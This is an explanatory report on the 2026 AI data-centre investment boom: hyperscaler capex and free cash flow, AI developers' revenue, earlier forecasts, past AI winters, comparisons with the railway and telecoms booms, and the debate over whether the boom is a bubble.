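Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and cash capex about 70%. At those rates, capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter, making free cash flow (operating cash flow minus cash capex) negative. Epoch AI called this a simple extrapolation, and the date ranged from the second to the fourth quarter depending on where the fitted period started.

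Capex overtook operating cash flow when forecast. Ehsan reports operating cash flow of $542.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026, $14 billion less than capex. A year earlier the companies had a surplus of $143.5 billion. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese review of the results, gives third-quarter free cash flow of −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and +$18.6 billion for Microsoft. Those four alone were $26 billion short, more than the whole nine-month deficit, so the deficit arose in the third quarter.

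Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. It expected Alphabet to go negative in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but Alphabet did so in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta in the third. One-off costs contributed, including a $5.2 billion European fine that Alphabet paid, so a single quarter may exaggerate the change.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. All five remain profitable, but they need money from elsewhere. They cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt, and on 29 October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar issue since 2017. Fortune (2026) reports a forecast by the bank JPMorgan that highly rated companies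 will borrow more than $2.1 trillion for data centres over five years. The investment firm PIMCO also counted $822 billion of future lease payments that the hyperscalers had not yet put on their balance sheets.

### Users, revenue and losses

Estimates of AI use vary widely depending on who is surveyed and what the questions cover. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed an online sample of roughly 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They described generative AI, gave ChatGPT as an example, and asked whether respondents used it for their job or outside it. In August 2025, 54.6% said they used it, up from 44.6% a year earlier, and 37.4% of employed respondents said they used it for their job.

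The US Census Bureau surveys a sample of about 1.2 million firms, with a different group answering every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether the firm had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The Bureau then asked about AI use in any business function instead, and the share jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. The gap between the two surveys is smaller than it looks because most firms are very small, each firm counts equally, and employees may use chatbots without the owner knowing.

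OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. About 50 million of them paid for a subscription. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, while press reports put its spending on cloud computing alone at $16 billion. In the first half of that year, the company lost $13.5 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion, though much of the loss came from revaluing investors' rights to shares. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

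Anthropic is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that its run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Customers wanted coding tools and agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has also risen, from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The Information reported that the company used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024.

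These two developers are only part of the demand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems or serves other cloud customers. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google, partly because it had begun selling its own chips. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $17.8 billion. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue it has not yet recorded. The demand is real, but some of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay their cloud bills partly with money from investors, including the cloud companies.

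### Forecasts made during the boom

In September 2023, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated how much revenue would justify the spending. He doubled Nvidia's annual chip sales of about $50 billion to cover buildings and energy, then doubled the result so that the businesses using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin, which gave $200 billion. In June 2024 he repeated the calculation with chip sales of $150 billion and got $600 billion. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares that figure with actual AI revenue of roughly $50 billion to $100 billion.

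Cahn was right that revenue would trail far behind spending, but his formula almost guarantees a gap during a boom. It compares each year's purchases with that year's revenue, although the equipment earns money for several years. Revenue has to match his figure only once spending levels off. For 2026, the formula requires well over $1 trillion in revenue. The bank Goldman Sachs has a far lower estimate, that the five largest companies need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027*, a report in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. Cahn also wrote in 2024 that the chip shortage had passed its peak, which now looks wrong. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Amazon expects to fall short of demand through 2027.

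Goldman Sachs had published its own doubts in June 2024, in *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Jim Covello, its head of equity research, asked what problem AI would solve that was worth the trillion dollars companies were about to spend. He thought the technology was not built for the complex problems that would justify the cost. Some of his colleagues disagreed in the same report. The demand for coding agents is evidence against Covello's view of what AI can do, but the companies' negative free cash flow leaves his question about returns open. Both sceptics and believers underestimated the spending. Dubach quotes a Goldman Sachs projection of $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2027, and four companies will have spent about that much by the end of 2026.

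Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected much more. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he projected that by about 2026 the largest training cluster would have the computing power of a million H100s and draw a gigawatt, and that the world would invest about $500 billion a year in AI. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the largest sites draw close to a gigawatt. Investment has also passed his figure if, as IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimates, about 75% of hyperscaler capex goes to AI. At that share, the five companies alone will invest nearly $600 billion in AI this year.

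There is less evidence for his prediction of how developers would use such clusters. A million H100s running for 100 days at 35% of their top speed would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a thirtieth of that. Companies have built the sites he foresaw, but they use much of the capacity to serve customers and run experiments. He also expected investment to reach $2 trillion in 2028, which would require it to double in both 2027 and 2028 from his 2026 figure.

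*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast the world's AI computing capacity. It started from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and assumed growth of 2.25× a year, which gives about 18 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's count of chips sold by then is roughly 20 million. The scenario's fictional leading company had 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million and 1.9 gigawatts.

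The scenario's main claim was that AI systems would outperform the best human programmers by early 2027 and then speed up AI research itself. Its authors later moved their expected dates back by several years, and early in 2026 they judged that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In an update on 10 November 2026, they all said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That speed-up is much harder to measure than chip sales, so the accuracy of their hardware forecast is little reason to trust the new dates.

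### Expectations for 2027

Forecasts of capex in 2027 range from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the lowest, from the banks Evercore and Bank of America. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the average of analysts' forecasts. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports a forecast from the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports one from the research firm TrendForce.

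| Forecast | Coverage | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Evercore and Bank of America | AI-related capex | $1 trillion |
| Analysts' consensus (Vanguard) | Hyperscalers | about $1.1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | Five American companies | $1.2 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | The same five and SpaceX | over $1.3 trillion |
| Epoch AI's trend, extended | Five American companies | about $1.3 trillion |
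| TrendForce | Five American and four Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion |

Much of the range comes from how many companies each forecaster counts. The consensus implies growth of about 40% over 2026, Goldman Sachs more than 50%, TrendForce 60% and Epoch AI's trend 72%. The forecasters disagree more about what comes afterwards. The consensus is that spending will stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030, which would end the exponential growth within about a year. Analysts' forecasts for 2026 were far too low, so there is some reason to doubt the plateau they predict.

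But growth now depends on outside money in a way it did not in 2025. The five companies' operating cash flow ran at an annual rate of about $720 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If it grows another 23%, they will have about $890 billion to spend in 2027. Before any dividends, spending at the consensus forecast would leave them roughly $210 billion short, and spending on Epoch AI's trend would leave them about $430 billion short, less whatever they acquire on finance leases. JPMorgan expected them to sell about $250 billion of bonds in 2026.

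## How the boom compares with earlier AI booms and investment booms

The companies building data centres now need money from lenders and shareholders, and AI has lost its backers before. In periods known as AI winters, funding and interest fell because the technology had not met expectations. Most histories count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s.

### The first AI boom, 1956 to 1973

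The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. After that, most of the field's money came from the American military. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023) that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of ARPA's money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any commitment to deliver something specific.

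Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". AI laboratories at the time had almost nothing to sell, which Haigh thinks may be the main reason they depended so heavily on a few government sponsors.

Those sponsors lost patience one at a time. The US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation by 1966, when a scientific committee called ALPAC reported that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Funding then stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had achieved the impact its researchers promised, and the council cut its support. The same year Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose.

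Haigh doubts that this amounted to a winter. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so a few famous laboratories may well have suffered while the field spread elsewhere.

### Expert systems in the 1980s

The second boom was in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers write down after interviewing specialists. Governments paid for much of it, this time out of fear of Japan, whose trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 with a ten-year budget of about $450 million. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme, and DARPA, formerly ARPA, spent about $1 billion over a decade on its Strategic Computing programme. The three programmes together cost about $2 billion, or perhaps $6 billion in today's money, which Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft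 and Meta now spend in less than three days.

Corporations were also spending over $1 billion a year on AI by 1985, mostly on their own departments. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, helped attract them by claiming that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). The best evidence was XCON, a program that worked out how to assemble customers' orders at the computer maker DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

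Start-ups sold consulting, software for writing such rules, and Lisp machines, workstations designed for the programming language that AI researchers preferred. Symbolics, the largest maker of these machines, had product revenue of $101.6 million in 1986. Cheaper general-purpose workstations then caught up, and by 1988 the company's revenue had fallen to $55.6 million.

The software companies had different problems. Rules go out of date, and by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), a transcript of a reunion of the industry's founders, Brad Allen recalls that his company was making $1 million a month almost as soon as it shipped a product. He calls this an illusion, because federal money had distorted the founders' idea of the market and the first buyers were all early adopters. Many of these buyers then decided the software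 was too expensive or that they could build their own. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis that draws on more than twenty interviews, adds that the companies sold tools their customers lacked the expertise to use.

DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and Japan's project ended without commercial success. Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, had described almost exactly this sequence in 1984 as a worst case for the next five years, though he considered it unlikely.

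### Whether another winter is likely

The present boom has continued so far. Large companies have paid for most of it, at first from the profits of businesses such as advertising and retail. They sell chatbot subscriptions, coding agents and computing capacity. Some of the promises go further than Simon's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that feats like fixing the climate and discovering all of physics will eventually become commonplace.

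The argument that AI booms end in winters rests on two cases, and Haigh's membership figures weaken the first case. The present boom also has far more customers. Most expert-system companies stalled at $10 million to $30 million in annual revenue, while Anthropic's annual run rate was approaching $45 billion in May 2026. The machines Simon predicted never arrived, but recent models have repeatedly exceeded forecasters' expectations on tests of language and mathematics.

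The distorted demand that Allen describes is the more worrying precedent. Investors fund part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cloud bills, so cloud sales overstate what the final users of AI are willing to pay. If investors withdrew, data centre construction could fall sharply while people kept using the models. That would be a financial bust without an AI winter, and railways and telecoms are better precedents for it than earlier AI booms.

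### Shares of GDP

Published figures for the boom's share of the American economy run from about 1% to over 7%, mainly because they count different things. The most careful comes from the economics writer Matthew Klein. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds up American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres. In the third quarter of 2026 it equalled 2.5% of GDP, against a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The excess is therefore

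2.5% − 1.3% = 1.2% of GDP,

or roughly $380 billion a year if GDP is about $32 trillion.

The 2.5% includes office laptops and phone networks that companies would have bought anyway, so the 1.2% is closer to the effect of AI. It is still approximate, because higher memory prices inflate it and it omits software, where spending has grown no faster than before ChatGPT.

Other figures are based on company accounts. *Valuing AI* (2026), by Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial bubbles, and the investor Jeremy Grantham, cites an estimate for the hyperscalers. The largest figure is from Dhaval Joshi, then a strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research. It covers all technology investment, although GMT Eight's summary of his note, *Learning From History* (2026), at one point calls it AI spending.

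| Share of US GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | Klein's excess over the usual level, third quarter of 2026 |
| 1.3% | Hyperscalers' capex, estimate from January 2026 (Chancellor) |
| 2.5% | All US spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells, third quarter of 2026 (Klein) |
| About 3% | Worldwide capex of six companies, at the third-quarter rate of $1 trillion a year (from Klein's total) |
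| 7.2% | All US technology investment, January 2026 (Joshi) |

The six companies' capex exceeds Klein's 2.5% because it includes sites abroad and other assets, such as Amazon's warehouses. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) also estimates 1%, but for AI's contribution to economic growth in 2025, not its share of the economy.

### Railways and telecoms

British railway investment peaked at around 7% of national income in the 1840s, according to an estimate by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko that Chancellor cites. Klein's 2.5% for the AI boom is a fairer comparison than Joshi's 7.2%, because the railway figure covers a single new technology. By Klein's figure, the AI boom is about a third as large as the railway boom was, relative to the economy.

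Technology investment has exceeded its long-term trend by less in this boom than in the dot-com boom. It was a larger share of GDP at the start of 2026 (7.2%) than around 2000 (6.4%), but that share has trended upward by 0.7 points a decade from about 1% in 1950. The trend level was 4.5% in 2000 and about 6.3% at the start of 2026, so investment was nearly 2 points above trend in 2000 and about 1 point above it in 2026.

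Railway companies sold shares for a tenth of their price upfront and collected the rest later, so buyers still owed large sums when the mania ended. Telecoms companies financed their capacity almost entirely with debt, long before revenue caught up, according to Haver Analytics. The hyperscalers have borrowed too, but they are in a much stronger position because their combined operating cash flow covered their capex until the third quarter of 2026. Their closest equivalent to the railway investors' obligations is the $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet started.

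The new railways also needed implausible growth. A contemporary calculated that traffic and revenue would have to rise at least fivefold in five years, or 38% a year, to earn the expected 10% return. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses are now growing faster than that, but they would have to sustain that rate for years. Telecoms companies justified their cables by saying that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, or grew about 12.5× a year. Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T found at the time that it only doubled each year. This led to a glut of cable, whereas prices for renting AI chips rose in early 2026.

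American shares are almost as expensive as they were in 2000. The ratio of share prices to average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years peaked at 32.6 before the crash of 1929 and at 43.5 in early 2000, and stood at about 40 in January 2026. But the leading companies look cheaper than those of the internet boom. Ren and Reinicke (2026), in *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?*, note that Cisco, which made internet equipment, once traded at over 200 times its annual earnings, against less than 50 for Nvidia. After earlier booms, British railway shares eventually lost more than 65% of their value, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost nearly 80%.

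The AI boom compares worst with earlier booms on how long its assets last. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) calls it a "productive bubble" whose infrastructure will probably outlast the companies paying for it, as railways and unused fibre did. That is plausible for buildings and power connections, but chips age much faster. Google and Microsoft now spread the cost of servers over six years, up from three in 2020. A server therefore keeps half its value in their accounts after three years, but only 38% would be left at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues estimated for AI chips. The current shortage helps old chips hold their value, but if a glut followed, later companies would inherit much less than the telecoms bust left behind.

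### The arguments over a bubble

Grantham calls any asset price a bubble if it is two standard deviations above its long-run trend. His firm, GMO, studied more than 300 cases and found that in large, developed stock markets, prices had always fallen back to their trend. The only exception so far is the American market since its peak in December 2021, which dropped by a quarter in 2022 and then recovered after ChatGPT appeared. Grantham still expects it to fall back to trend, but it has gone nearly five years without doing so, so his rule is little help in predicting when it will.

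Those who reject the bubble label point to profits. Ren and Reinicke quote Richard Clode, a fund manager at Janus Henderson, who saw no sign in January that share prices no longer reflected earnings growth. Gene Goldman, the chief investment officer of Cetera Financial Group, also did not think AI stocks were in a bubble.

The best reply is that the boom itself inflates those profits. Chancellor quotes the strategist Gerard Minack, who points out that a company selling equipment reports its profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Suppose a chipmaker spends $20 billion making servers and sells them for $60 billion. It reports a $40 billion profit that year, while a buyer spreading the cost over six years records only $10 billion of it. The two companies' combined profit rises by $30 billion, even if the buyer has not yet earned anything from the servers. If orders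 then stop, the chipmaker loses that profit while the buyer keeps recording the annual cost. Nvidia's moderate price relative to earnings is therefore reassuring only if its sales last.

Circular deals add to this concern. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. Amazon invests in Anthropic, which rents Amazon's computers. Chancellor compares such deals with the loans that Nortel and Lucent made to their telecoms customers, which increased sales at first but later led to losses. An investor in OpenAI does own part of a company with paying users, and the hyperscalers buy most of their chips with money from their other businesses. But the deals make suppliers' sales depend on the same investor confidence that keeps their customers funded. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the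 AI CAPEX Infrastructure Spending Frenzy?* warns that if Nvidia withdraws, AI developers may have to delay or reduce their spending.

Productivity is a better test of whether AI investment is paying off than GDP, because investment counts towards GDP whether or not it ever earns a return. Axios reported on 25 November that American GDP had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of AI construction, though much of the equipment is imported, which reduces its contribution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI is making the whole economy more efficient, the effect is still too small to see in that figure. Electricity and computers also took years to raise measured productivity, so this is stronger evidence against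 quick returns than against eventual ones.

Investors became much more doubtful about AI in November. NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reports that on 20 November the S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its October record. Nvidia fell 13.8% that day, and Anthropic fell 9.1% the day after its shares began trading. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, welcomed the fall, arguing that a bubble does more damage the longer it grows. The fall may have been the start of a bust, but the S&P 500 recovered from one of similar size in March 2025. Nvidia had also just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal, so its share price is a poor measure of what investors think of AI.

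### Joshi's forecast for 2026

Few people who argue from history give a date, but Joshi did. In January 2026 he predicted that the investment wave would probably end that year. GMT Eight explains his method, which takes technology investment as a share of GDP and measures how far its growth over ten years exceeds the long-run trend:

excess = (share now − share ten years earlier) − 0.7 points.

The personal-computer boom of the 1980s, the internet boom and the remote-work boom of 2020–21 all ended after this excess reached about 1 to 1.5 points. The excess was still lower in January 2026, but Joshi calculated that the hyperscalers' plans would raise it to that level by the end of the year.

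Going by Klein's figures, Joshi seems to have been about right on the amount. Spending on equipment and data-centre shells was 1.2 points above normal by the third quarter, and software was on trend. But the companies have since raised their plans, and forecasters expect considerably more spending in 2027. The boom has almost certainly lasted longer than he predicted. In August Joshi told Fortune that capex would most likely peak in late 2026 or the first half of 2027 (Lichtenberg 2026, *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says*).

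His stock market forecasts had mixed results. He expected the S&P 500 to beat the Nasdaq, and on 20 November the S&P 500 was slightly up for the year while the Nasdaq was down. He also expected shares to beat cash, but they had not done so by then. He expected falling interest rates to soften the adjustment, but the yield on ten-year government bonds was 4.93%, and Federal Reserve officials had signalled that they might raise rates in December.

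Three earlier peaks are weak evidence for a limit, particularly when one of them came during a pandemic. It also matters who is paying, which the limit doesn't reflect. Companies with large profits and access to the bond market can keep investing past the point where earlier booms stopped. But if lenders become less willing to finance them, the boom could end at almost any level of spending.
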